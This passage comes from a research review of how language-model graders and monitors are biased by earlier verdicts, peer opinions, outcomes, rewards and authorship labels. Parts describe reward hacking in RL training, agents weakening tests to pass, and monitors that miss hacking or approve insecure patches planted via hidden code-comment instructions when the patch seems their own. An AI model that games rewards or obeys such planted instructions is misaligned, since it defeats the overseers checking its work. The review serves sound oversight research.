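| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 | 120 | 62.8% | 62% |

A reviewer who contradicted Opus every time would be right only 24% of the time, so the fall in accuracy in the fifth column is less alarming than it looks. Notes from a reviewer who was right more than two-thirds of the time would improve all four judges. Real reviewers may need to be right more often than these figures suggest, because their mistakes are likely to overlap with the judge's, as the classifier's did with GPT-4.1's.

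If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, then by the same arithmetic Opus with the note would be right about 87% of the time. A team with a reviewer that reliable would do better to use the reviewer's verdict alone.

### Calibrating the grader or withholding the review

Brown and colleagues argue for "calibration, not censorship", meaning that a grader should see the earlier verdict but credit it only when its own investigation confirms it. Their main evidence is the cases where a note led the grader to correct its verdict. Hiding every note would have left the false claim about the film undetected, and when they tried instructing graders to resist notes, many good corrections were lost along with the bad ones.

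Nobody has yet shown how to build such a grader, and Brown and colleagues describe it as an open problem. Over-trust makes the problem hard, since the judges often deferred to the note even when they had the evidence against it. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant metadata where the workflow allows it.

A perfectly calibrated grader would accept an earlier verdict only when its own evidence supported it, so the verdict would mainly be useful for showing it where to look. A builder could give the grader that guidance without the verdict. For the login bug, the guidance could be "check whether the agent changed the tests," which doesn't say that the run failed. Requests to check swayed Sonnet much less than assertions did, although Brown and colleagues didn't test whether such requests would preserve the helpful flips.

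After the second grader gives its verdict, a program or a person can compare it with the one in the withheld review and send disagreements for a closer look. That comparison is informative only if the second grader hasn't seen the first verdict, because otherwise agreement may just be deference.

Keeping reviews separate matters most when several graders vote, because judges on panels such as Kohli's make many of the same mistakes even before they see each other's answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that in up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored these shared errors.

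Showing the grader an earlier review is most justified when the review contains evidence the grader can't obtain, such as a user's report that the login still fails on an old phone. It is also reasonable when someone has measured the reviewer's accuracy on similar runs and found it well above break-even. Without such a measurement, it is safer to withhold the verdict until the grader has recorded its own.

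### Majorities and the opinions of other models

Judges may also see what a crowd or a group of other models thinks. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers. The table shows how many more verdicts changed with this sentence than when the researchers repeated the original prompt.

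| Judge | Extra verdicts changed per 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 |

The 2026 models resisted the claimed majority better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but not consistently better than GPT-4o. These results don't show that the newer models would resist Brown and colleagues' note. An anonymous majority is a weaker cue than an expert who has examined the run, and the models judged pairs of written answers rather than runs.

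When several models discuss a question, the judge may read their discussion as well as the final answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers with and without the views of six simulated people. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when the simulated people were all right and lower ones when they were all wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5 7B hardly reacted.

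This can distort research on how models influence each other. Suppose an experiment measures how much worse an agent's answers become after it hears wrong opinions. If the judge also reads those opinions, a Mistral judge would exaggerate the damage and a Gemma judge would understate it. Averaging their scores could hide the problem, because their errors would partly cancel out. Guerra and colleagues suggest having the judge rate the answer before it sees the discussion.

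Peer opinions can do more damage when a whole panel reads them. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small and medium-sized open-weight models judge whether texts were unsafe. Each model judged a text alone, then again after a message in which six simulated peers either gave the wrong label or abstained.

| Share of harmless texts flagged as unsafe | Average model | Majority vote of six |
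|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36% | 22% |
| After peers abstained | 57% | 43% |
| After peers gave the wrong label | 88% | 100% |

When the models were shown the wrong label, majority voting added to the mistakes because the message had pushed most of them the same way. With even one wrong peer, the share of harmless texts that models changed from "safe" to "unsafe" rose by about 12 percentage points. As with the notes on agent runs, the influence was stronger towards the unfavourable verdict. Models that disagreed with their peers switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time and to "safe" only 17% of the time, so the panel missed few additional harmful texts.

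## Task outcomes and rewards

A run has a result that is separate from any reviewer's opinion, which can be mistaken. For example, after an agent finishes working on a login page, the page either accepts an empty password or rejects it. A grader may see that result, or a score or training reward that a program or another model computed from the agent's work. Whether to include any of these in the grader's prompt depends on the question the grader has to answer.

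### Three questions about the same run

| Question | In the login example | What the result contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run succeed? | Does the site now reject an empty password? | The answer |
| Was the agent's conduct sound, given what it knew? | Was it reasonable to change the password check without asking the owners first? | Some evidence at best, and a source of bias |
| Did the agent earn its score honestly? | Did the tests pass because the bug is gone, or because the agent weakened them? | Often a necessary part of the answer, alongside the score |

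A judge deciding whether a run succeeded may accept the agent's false claim of success if it can't see the result. Advani, cited in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), calls this problem "false success".

The question about conduct is about a decision the agent made before there was any result. Suppose the agent restarts the website at 3 a.m., when traffic is lowest, and a power cut hits during the restart. The run fails, but the choice of time was sensible. An agent that restarts the site at noon without any problems gets a better result from a worse decision.

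A grader usually needs to see both the score and the result to judge whether the agent earned its score fairly, because reward hacking often shows up as a mismatch between them. If the tests pass on a site that still accepts empty passwords, either the tests are weak or the agent altered them. If the tests fail on a working site, they are probably faulty, like the CORE-Bench check that rejected 96.12. An agent can also cheat and still produce a good result, for example by copying a working fix from an answer file it was not supposed to open.

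*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that the expert labels in AgentRewardBench cover success, side effects and repetition, but don't separate doing the task correctly from complying with a policy document. For example, a customer-service agent could issue the refund a customer asked for and break the shop's refund policy by doing so.

### How people judge decisions after the fact

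In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave participants a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Fischhoff told one group nothing about how the war ended and told each of four other groups that a different ending was the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

| Ending | Average estimate without knowing the ending | Average estimate after being told that it happened |
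|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People thought that whichever ending they heard had been more likely all along. They also gave more weight to the facts in the passage that fitted that ending. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, and they still overestimated its likelihood. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

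Outcome bias is a related error, in which people rate a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five studies with students. In one case, a physician had to decide whether a 55-year-old man with chest pain should have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients who had it died from it. The physician went ahead, and the patient recovered in one version of the case and died in another.

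The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-makers had, but they still rated the thinking behind decisions as better, and the decision-makers as more competent, when things turned out well. With monetary gambles, they also rated the thinking as better when the rejected option would have turned out badly. The students who were asked said outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, but their own ratings showed the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the bias again with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, including among participants who said outcomes should not count.

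Hindsight bias and outcome bias could affect a grader differently. Suppose an agent's database update goes wrong. A grader with hindsight bias concludes that the agent should have seen the failure coming. A grader with outcome bias may accept that the risk was small and worth taking, yet still give the agent a lower mark. Stating the risk in the prompt might reduce hindsight bias, but it may not prevent outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey's students showed even though they knew that the risk was 8%.

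### When a result is fair evidence about a decision

Good decisions succeed more often than bad ones, so a result is some evidence about the decision behind it. Baron and Hershey removed this reason for considering results by giving their students all the relevant information. Graders often know less than those students did. They may see a shortened record, or lack the expertise to tell a good database design from a poor one.

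Suppose that sound decisions succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 40%, and that a grader thinks a particular decision is equally likely to be either. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the probability that the decision was sound to

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 64%

A failure lowers it to 33%. The effect shrinks as the grader becomes surer of its own assessment:

| Probability that the decision was sound, before the result | After a success | After a failure |
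|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 33% |
| 90% | 94% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A grader that can already assess a decision fully learns nothing about its quality from the result, so any change the result makes to its verdict is bias. A grader that can't assess the decision at all should give the result limited weight. If half of all decisions were sound, and the grader called every successful decision sound and every failed one poor, it would be right on 65 of 100. Repeated results are more informative. Three independent successes from the same way of deciding would raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to about 84%.

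Knowing the result can also help a grader decide which parts of the record to check. Suppose an agent cleaning up a server deletes a folder it thinks is unused, and the next morning the website's images are missing. If the grader searches the record and finds that the agent had opened a settings file naming the folder as the image store, that proves the agent was careless. If the record instead shows that the owners had told the agent the folder was unused, and nothing in it suggested otherwise, the missing images are no reason to criticise the agent.

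Even this use of the result carries some risk. Fischhoff's participants gave more weight to facts that fitted the ending they knew, and a grader told about the missing images may likewise treat one line among hundreds in a settings file as an obvious warning. Once the line's importance is clear, it is hard to judge whether the agent should have noticed it.

### Hindsight in language models

Tests designed for people have found similar effects in language models. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. In each test, they compared a model's answers to two versions of a management decision that differed only in the detail meant to trigger the bias. They ran 1,000 tests for each bias, and all 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models. The models date from 2024 or earlier,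 and the tests did not involve grading agents.

Legal and medical judgments are closer to grading, because they require deciding whether someone acted reasonably. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites two such studies. Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment on how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' judgments shifted when the models saw a patient's complete timeline, including what happened later.

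Withholding the result from a grader may not be enough if its training data included that result. *HindsightBench* (2026), whose leaderboard covers 15 models, tests reasoning about dated decisions, such as what to trade in September 2008. A model can use information from training about what happened next without mentioning it, and this advantage persists even when researchers remove company names. The paper cites Li and colleagues (2025), who found that trading agents' Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell by half for periods after their training data ended. HindsightBench checks for such knowledge by observing a model's behaviour on the task itself.

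The same problem could affect a grader that reviews an agent's forecast of an election. If its training data include the result, the grader may judge an incorrect forecast to be poorly argued even though its prompt doesn't say who won. This is less of a concern for a private task, such as fixing the login bug on one company's website, because the result is unlikely to be in any training data.

### Lessons written after good and bad luck

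Some agents write a lesson after each run and read it before later ones. To write a useful lesson, a model has to judge what the run's result shows about the agent's decisions. Nakayashiki tested whether a lesson drawn from a result that was pure chance can mislead the agent in later runs.

The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index. For each task, the agent could use either of two tools, and a log showed how often each had worked over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%, so one more failure wasn't enough to change which tool was the better choice. Nakayashiki wrote scripts of earlier runs in which an agent picked one of the tools and then succeeded or failed, whether or not it had picked the better one. A language model wrote a lesson from each run. A fresh session of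 the same model then saw the log, the previous run's result and one saved note, and chose a tool for the next run.

The table shows what happened after the better tool had failed by chance, averaged over 11 models.

| Saved note | Share of next runs in which the model chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson written after a success | 0.4% |
| A lesson written after the failure | 11.6% |
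| The same, with an added instruction to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand | 7.5% |
| A lesson from a single instruction for both results, with the option of recommending no change | 3.1% |

Every session included the news of the failure and the full log, so the lesson added no new facts about the tools. The first row shows that the news of the failure had little effect on its own. The lesson was also harmless when the previous run had succeeded, with only 0.2% choosing the worse tool. A lucky success did much less harm than an unlucky failure. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the unrelated fact.

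Not all of the 11.6% were clear mistakes. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. It was about 18 points in the other half, where the log had no information on whether failures were independent, so a model could reasonably suspect that a tool which had just failed was still broken.

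The rates also differed widely between models. With the lesson written after the failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 28% and Mistral Large 4 17%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Opus wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". The instruction to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate from 12.5% to zero but did not help Mistral Large 4, whose rate was 18.4% with it. A builder who relies on such an instruction should therefore test it on the grader they plan to use.

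Nakayashiki preregistered the design and analysis, which makes the numbers more trustworthy. But the experiment measured which tool a model chose next, not whether the lesson's writer thought the earlier choice was bad. In three of the misleading lessons printed in the paper, the writer advised switching tools after an error within a run, and the reader applied this advice to the start of the next run. The standard instruction for writing lessons after a failure is to include recovery procedures, so some of the effect may come from misapplied recovery advice rather than outcome bias. The single instruction used after both successes and failures had no such requirement, which may be partly why it worked better.

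### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A good result can also lead a grader to miss bad work. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "fallacy oversight" for one form of this, where a judge sees that the final answer is correct and ignores errors in the reasoning. For example, someone might argue that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The conclusion is true, but the same rule would wrongly make 3.8 greater than 3.95.

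Ye and colleagues built a test from 500 maths and science questions, each with two answers for a judge to compare. Six judges from 2024 scored between 0.917 (ChatGPT) and 0.985 (Claude 3.5) on the study's measure of robustness, where 1 is perfect.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* repeated the test in October 2026 with newer judges. Both answers to each question reached the correct result, but one explained it better. The researchers then broke the reasoning in the better answer, so a careful judge should have switched to the other. The table shows how often judges failed to switch, minus the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers repeated the original prompt.

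| Judge | Broken arguments overlooked per 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 |

The newer judges overlook far fewer broken arguments than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but none does better than GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo's result is much worse here than in 2024, when Ye and colleagues tested it under the name ChatGPT. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the original data always put the better answer first and the repeat randomised the order.

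These tests are easier than judging an agent's run. The arguments are short, and the judge can compare the broken one with a sound one. In a run with hundreds of steps, the flawed step may be hard to find, and there is usually no second run to compare it with. The tests also don't include broken arguments that lead to wrong answers, so they show that judges miss some flaws, but not how many of those they miss because the answer is right.

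If a grader only judges whether a run succeeded, overlooking a flaw of this kind may do no harm, since the answer is correct. The oversight matters more when the verdict is used as a training reward, because training would then reinforce a method that happened to work once.

### Finding the fault in a failed run

When a run fails, developers often ask a grader which step caused the failure. Asking this necessarily reveals that the run failed, but the builder can choose whether to also show the grader the correct answer to the task.

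*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. The researchers tested graders in two settings. In one, the grader saw the correct answer to the task, as a developer would when debugging on practice problems. In the other, it saw only the record of the run, as it would in real use.

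The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. These figures average the two settings, so they don't show how much the correct answer helped. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o, so current models may well do better.

Knowing the correct answer can help a grader trace an error back to its source. If the agents reported a population of 40,000 and the right figure is 400,000, the grader can look for the step where the agents dropped a zero. The answer is less useful when the agents planned poorly at the start, because many plans could have led to the right figure.

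A failure may also have no single step that caused it. Suppose one agent chooses a vague search term, a second misreads the page it finds, and a third approves the result without checking. Any of the three could have prevented the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible explanations. The paper reports that a language model run several times with high randomness gave answers that reflected the range of views among human experts, and that it performed well when the scoring accepted more than one explanation. Some of the low accuracy on Who&When may therefore come from scoring that accepts only one.

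Asking for the cause of a failure can mislead a grader. Nakayashiki cites a 2026 study in which systems that propose changes to the software around an agent added safeguards against failures that had never happened. One cause was an instruction that presupposed a failure. A grader that must name a faulty step will name one even if the run failed because a website was down. Builders can reduce this risk by allowing the answer "no fault by the agent".

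### Monitoring training with and without the reward

During training, a monitor may look for signs that a model has learned to exploit its reward, and it seems obvious to show the monitor that reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using CHERRL, a training environment whose reward contains a known flaw.

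The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow instructions or answer health questions, with a language model scoring its responses. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the score whenever a response had a particular feature, such as praise for itself or the closing phrase "feel free". They recorded the reward with and without the bonus, so they could estimate when the model began to exploit it. They set this onset at the training step where the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common among the top-scoring responses. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight training runs.

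Two monitors then searched the logs of those six runs for the onset. Both used Qwen3.5-plus with the same prompt and read the model's reasoning and answers in three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. The only difference was that one monitor also saw the reward the model was trained on for each example. The researchers had removed anything that would reveal the bonus.

| Planted flaw | Estimated onset (training step) | Monitor without the reward | Monitor with the reward |
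|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 332 | 290 |
| Favoured words, instructions | 116 | 169 | 190 |
| Fixed format, instructions | 301 | 283 | 263 |
| Favoured words, health | 91 | Missed | Missed |
| Friendly tone, health | 68 | Missed | Missed |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | Missed | Missed |
| Total error on the runs detected | | 217 steps | 300 steps |

Both monitors missed the same three runs. On the other three, the monitor with the reward was further from the estimated onset than the one without it, by 42, 21 and 20 steps.

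Six runs are too few to settle much. Only three runs yielded a comparison, so even if the reward made no difference, the errors would all move in the same direction in a quarter of such experiments. A monitor that misses three runs out of six could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The monitors' estimates also varied between repeats. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test on four of the runs, a monitor's estimate for the same run typically varied by about 160 steps without the reward and 120 with it. The monitors differed by a total of 83 steps across three runs, which is small by comparison.

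The estimated onsets are uncertain too. For the fixed-format run, reasonable changes to the definition of onset move it from step 301 to as late as step 443. A monitor that raises the alarm more than 140 steps too early, as both did on the first run in the table, may have reacted to something other than the planted flaw.

The experiment doesn't support the idea that adding the reward to a simple monitor's prompt helps it detect reward hacking, but it also doesn't show that the reward is useless or harmful. Each monitor call covered a single training step. A high reward for one response looks like a sign of good work, and it becomes suspicious only when rewards keep rising while the responses don't improve.

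Wang and colleagues also built a detector that could compare training steps and run its own calculations on the rewards. It found the hacking in all six runs, with a total error of 120 steps. It had many advantages over the simple monitors, and the researchers did not test it without the reward, so the reward's contribution is unknown. The study examined short responses from one small model. An agent that rewrites its own tests leaves different evidence, and a monitor could compare the agent's reward with the state of the finished work.

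## The name of the model and other labels of authorship

The outcome of a run can be evidence of how well the agent worked, but the name of the model behind the agent doesn't change the work. Judges still favour some authors over others, and often favour their own work. Hiding the names only partly removes this bias.

### Quality, style and the label

A judge might prefer its own model's answer for three reasons. The answer may be better. The judge may favour the answer's style, since the same training shaped how the model writes and how it judges. Or the judge may be influenced by a label in the prompt that identifies who wrote the answer. Only style and labels can cause self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality justifies.

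If a judge favors an answer because it is better, the judge is right. If the authorship label sways the judge, the builder can remove the label. If the answer's style sways the judge, removing the label won't help, and the builder may need a judge from another developer.

Researchers measure the effect of a label by showing a judge identical text under different names. Quality and style stay the same, so only the name can explain a consistent change in the verdict. To test whether a judge favours its own answers even without labels, they hide the names and compare its rating of its own answer with other judges' ratings of that answer. This keeps a model that writes excellent answers from looking biased just because it rates them highly.

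### False names on blog posts

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni et al., 2025), three models each wrote short blog posts on ten topics. The same models then chose the best post on each topic. They saw the posts with no names, with the true names, and with two sets of false names. The table shows how often each judge chose its own post.

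| Judge | No name | True name | False name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 26% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% as "Claude" |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% | 18% as "Gemini", 54% as "ChatGPT" |

The names' reputations explain these results better than self-preference does. If the judges had simply favoured themselves, each would have chosen its own posts more often under its own name, but only Claude did. Gemini chose its own posts far less often when they were labelled "Gemini" and far more often when they were labelled "Claude".

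The paper reports shifts of up to 50 percentage points. The largest one described in its text is about 42 points, for Claude's own posts when the label changed from "Claude" to "Gemini". Ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved by 12 points at most. Choosing a single winner can turn a slight bias into a large swing, because a small preference can decide a close contest. The study covered only ten topics and three models, so its exact figures are uncertain.

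Newer judges may be less influenced by model names. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested this by giving the worse of two answers a famous model's name and the better one the name of an older, weaker model. None of the five language-model judges from 2026 met the study's threshold for bias, which required clear evidence that the names changed more than 5 in 100 verdicts beyond chance. Three of eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, did. The prompt told every judge to ignore the names, so the judges might show more bias without that instruction.

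### "Your own" and "another language model"

When Claude is the grader, the label "Claude" both identifies the work as its own and carries a reputation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated authorship from reputation by using the labels "your own selection" and "another language model" instead of real names.

They also removed writing style by having ten models each choose 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story ideas, so no selection contained a model's own wording. Each model repeated the task 30 times, and the same ten models rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. A simple program could still identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

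Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Most of that gap came from differences in the selections' quality and the judges' strictness. Once the researchers controlled for both and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, self-preference was 0.003 points.

The second experiment used pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally, one its own and one from another model. The judge then rated each selection under both labels.

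| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own model | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The authorship label moved scores by about 0.43 points, and the true source made almost no difference. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges raised scores for work labelled "your own" and lowered them for work labelled "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

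Story ideas are a matter of taste, so a label may influence judgements of them more. Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals after another model had rewritten them in a uniform style. The label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The effect was smaller than for story ideas. Neither test included agent runs or tasks with a known right answer.

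### Why revealing names changed little in a medical test

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found strong self-preference in judges that saw no names. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The researchers measured self-preference as

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author's own model

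If a judge puts its own answer in third place and the other judges put it in fourth on average, the rank bias is 1. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations with patients, which are conversations rather than agent runs, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

With the names hidden, the average bias was 1.24 places. When the researchers then revealed the true names on 200 of the questions, it fell slightly, to 1.15.

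This does not necessarily contradict the false-label studies, which measure something different. The medical measure cancels out any effect that all the judges share. Suppose the name "Claude Opus 5" makes every judge move that model's answer up one place. The rank the model gives its own answer and the average rank from the other judges both improve by one, so the rank bias stays the same. Saraf and colleagues would count the same change as a large effect of the label.

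A shared reputation could even make the bias look smaller. When names were hidden, Claude Opus 5 already ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, so it could hardly rank them higher. If the other judges ranked its answers higher after seeing the name, the gap between their rankings and Opus's would shrink. Opus was also the only judge whose individual change remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. But the judges may instead have become more careful not to favour themselves once they saw the names.

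The labels also differed. The phrase "your own selection" clearly identifies the model as the author, but a model may not recognise its own product name. In a test described below, GPT-5 was given a list of possible authors and reasoned that "gpt-5 isn't released yet".

The most important difference between the studies is probably the material the judges reviewed. Chae and colleagues removed the models' writing, and self-preference largely disappeared until they added labels. The medical answers kept their style, length and choice of evidence, so the judges had plenty to respond to before they saw any names. Together, the studies suggest that either labels or text can bias a judge without the other.

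Some of the medical bias may also reflect real disagreement about what makes a good answer. A model that ranks cautious answers highly will tend to write them too, and its ranking may sometimes be right. The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so the study can't show which judges were closer to expert opinion.

### Experts, humans and machines

Labels can also describe an author's status without naming a model. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested two judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. It gave each text a label, such as "written by a human author" or "generated by a large language model", then swapped the labels and repeated the test.

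With GPT-4o as the judge, the first story in each pair won 78% of the time when it had the human label and the other had the machine label. It won 62% of the time when the labels were swapped, a difference of 16 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was 22 points. On the factual questions, the human label added only 4 to 6 points.

The paper ranks the labels, from most to least favoured, as expert, human, language model and unknown source. It didn't compare experts with humans directly, so the evidence for ranking experts higher is indirect. On factual questions, GPT-4o favoured an expert over an unknown source by 18 points and a human over an unknown source by 7.

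Dates also mattered. Labelling one factual answer as written in 2025 and the other in 1950 moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 points. A date can be useful evidence when a judge can't check whether an explanation is outdated. The 16-point shift that the same labels caused on short stories is harder to justify.

Two other studies show that the effect of authorship labels depends on the task. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and AI judges compared how well human and machine texts matched a literary style. Swapping the labels raised the share of people choosing the machine text by 13.7 points, from 47.8% to 61.5%, while the AI judges shifted by 34.3 points. But in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), where 505 people and three models assessed comments containing logical fallacies, the labels affected the people more, and the models' judgments stayed fairly stable.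 Literary style gives a judge less to check than a fallacy, which is present whoever wrote the comment.

### Influences that the explanation leaves out

Judges usually explain their verdicts, but a builder may not be able to detect bias by reading the explanations. In *The Silent Judge*, the judges never mentioned the labels, even when swapping them changed the result. They wrote about qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

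*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows results for the short stories. The first three columns give the favoured label's advantage in percentage points, and the last shows how often the judge's explanation mentioned education when an education label was present.

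| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over machine | Educated over uneducated | Explanations mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku favoured the "educated" author by 65 points but mentioned education in only 1.5% of its explanations. Newer models may behave differently.

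The judges' explanations mentioned labels more often on the factual questions. Of Qwen3's explanations there, 76% mentioned education and 57% mentioned the date, but the date still moved its choices by 32 points. A mention doesn't prove that a label mattered, either. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's explanations on these questions, although swapping that label moved its choices by only 3 points. A builder can test whether a label matters by swapping it and comparing the verdicts.

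The effect of swapping labels also has to be measured carefully. Both papers call their measure a "verdict shift rate", but they calculate it as the difference between two selection rates, which counts only the net change. If a judge changes ten verdicts in favour of women and ten in favour of men, the measure is zero even though 20 verdicts changed. The small figures for gender, between −6 and 4 points, therefore show that the judges had no strong overall preference, but the label may still have changed individual verdicts.

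### Can a model recognise its own writing?

Hiding the model's name may not prevent favouritism if the judge can recognise its own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models could sometimes distinguish their own text from text by people and other models. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they also found that models that were better at this showed more self-preference. That correlation made self-recognition a leading explanation of favouritism.

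Later tests gave mixed results. The same paper cites Davidson and colleagues, who found no consistent self-recognition, because the models picked the answer they considered best. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites Ackerman and colleagues, who found that a small Llama model trained to follow instructions could recognise its own text, while the version without that training did poorly.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava et al., 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500. Each model had written a tenth of the texts. When asked whether it had written a text, a model could score 90% by always saying no, but the models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. When asked to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they were right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing.

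On the long texts, 97.7% of guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the guessing models often associated high-quality writing with these families. That fits the reputation effect in the blog-post study, where the name "Claude" attracted votes for posts Claude hadn't written.

But a judge can favour its own writing without recognising it. Chae and colleagues cite Wataoka and colleagues, who argue that judges favour text they find more predictable, as their own tends to be. They also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty assessing hard questions. If that is right, much of what earlier studies called self-preference may have little to do with authorship.

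### Monitors that assess their own actions

A prompt can also reveal authorship through its layout. Chat models read a conversation as a series of messages, each marked as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model itself. If a developer asks a coding agent to review its work in the same conversation, the work appears in an earlier message marked as the assistant's.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects models that monitor their own actions. In one test, GPT-5 wrote code patches and rated how likely they were to be correct. The area under the curve, which here is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a broken one, was 0.99 when the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the patch as a follow-up in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote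 and rated the patch in a single message. Ratings rose most for broken patches, which are the ones a monitor needs to catch.

In another setting, the researchers hid instructions in code comments to make the models write insecure patches. The monitors were up to five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as their own. Letting the monitors reason more didn't consistently reduce the effect.

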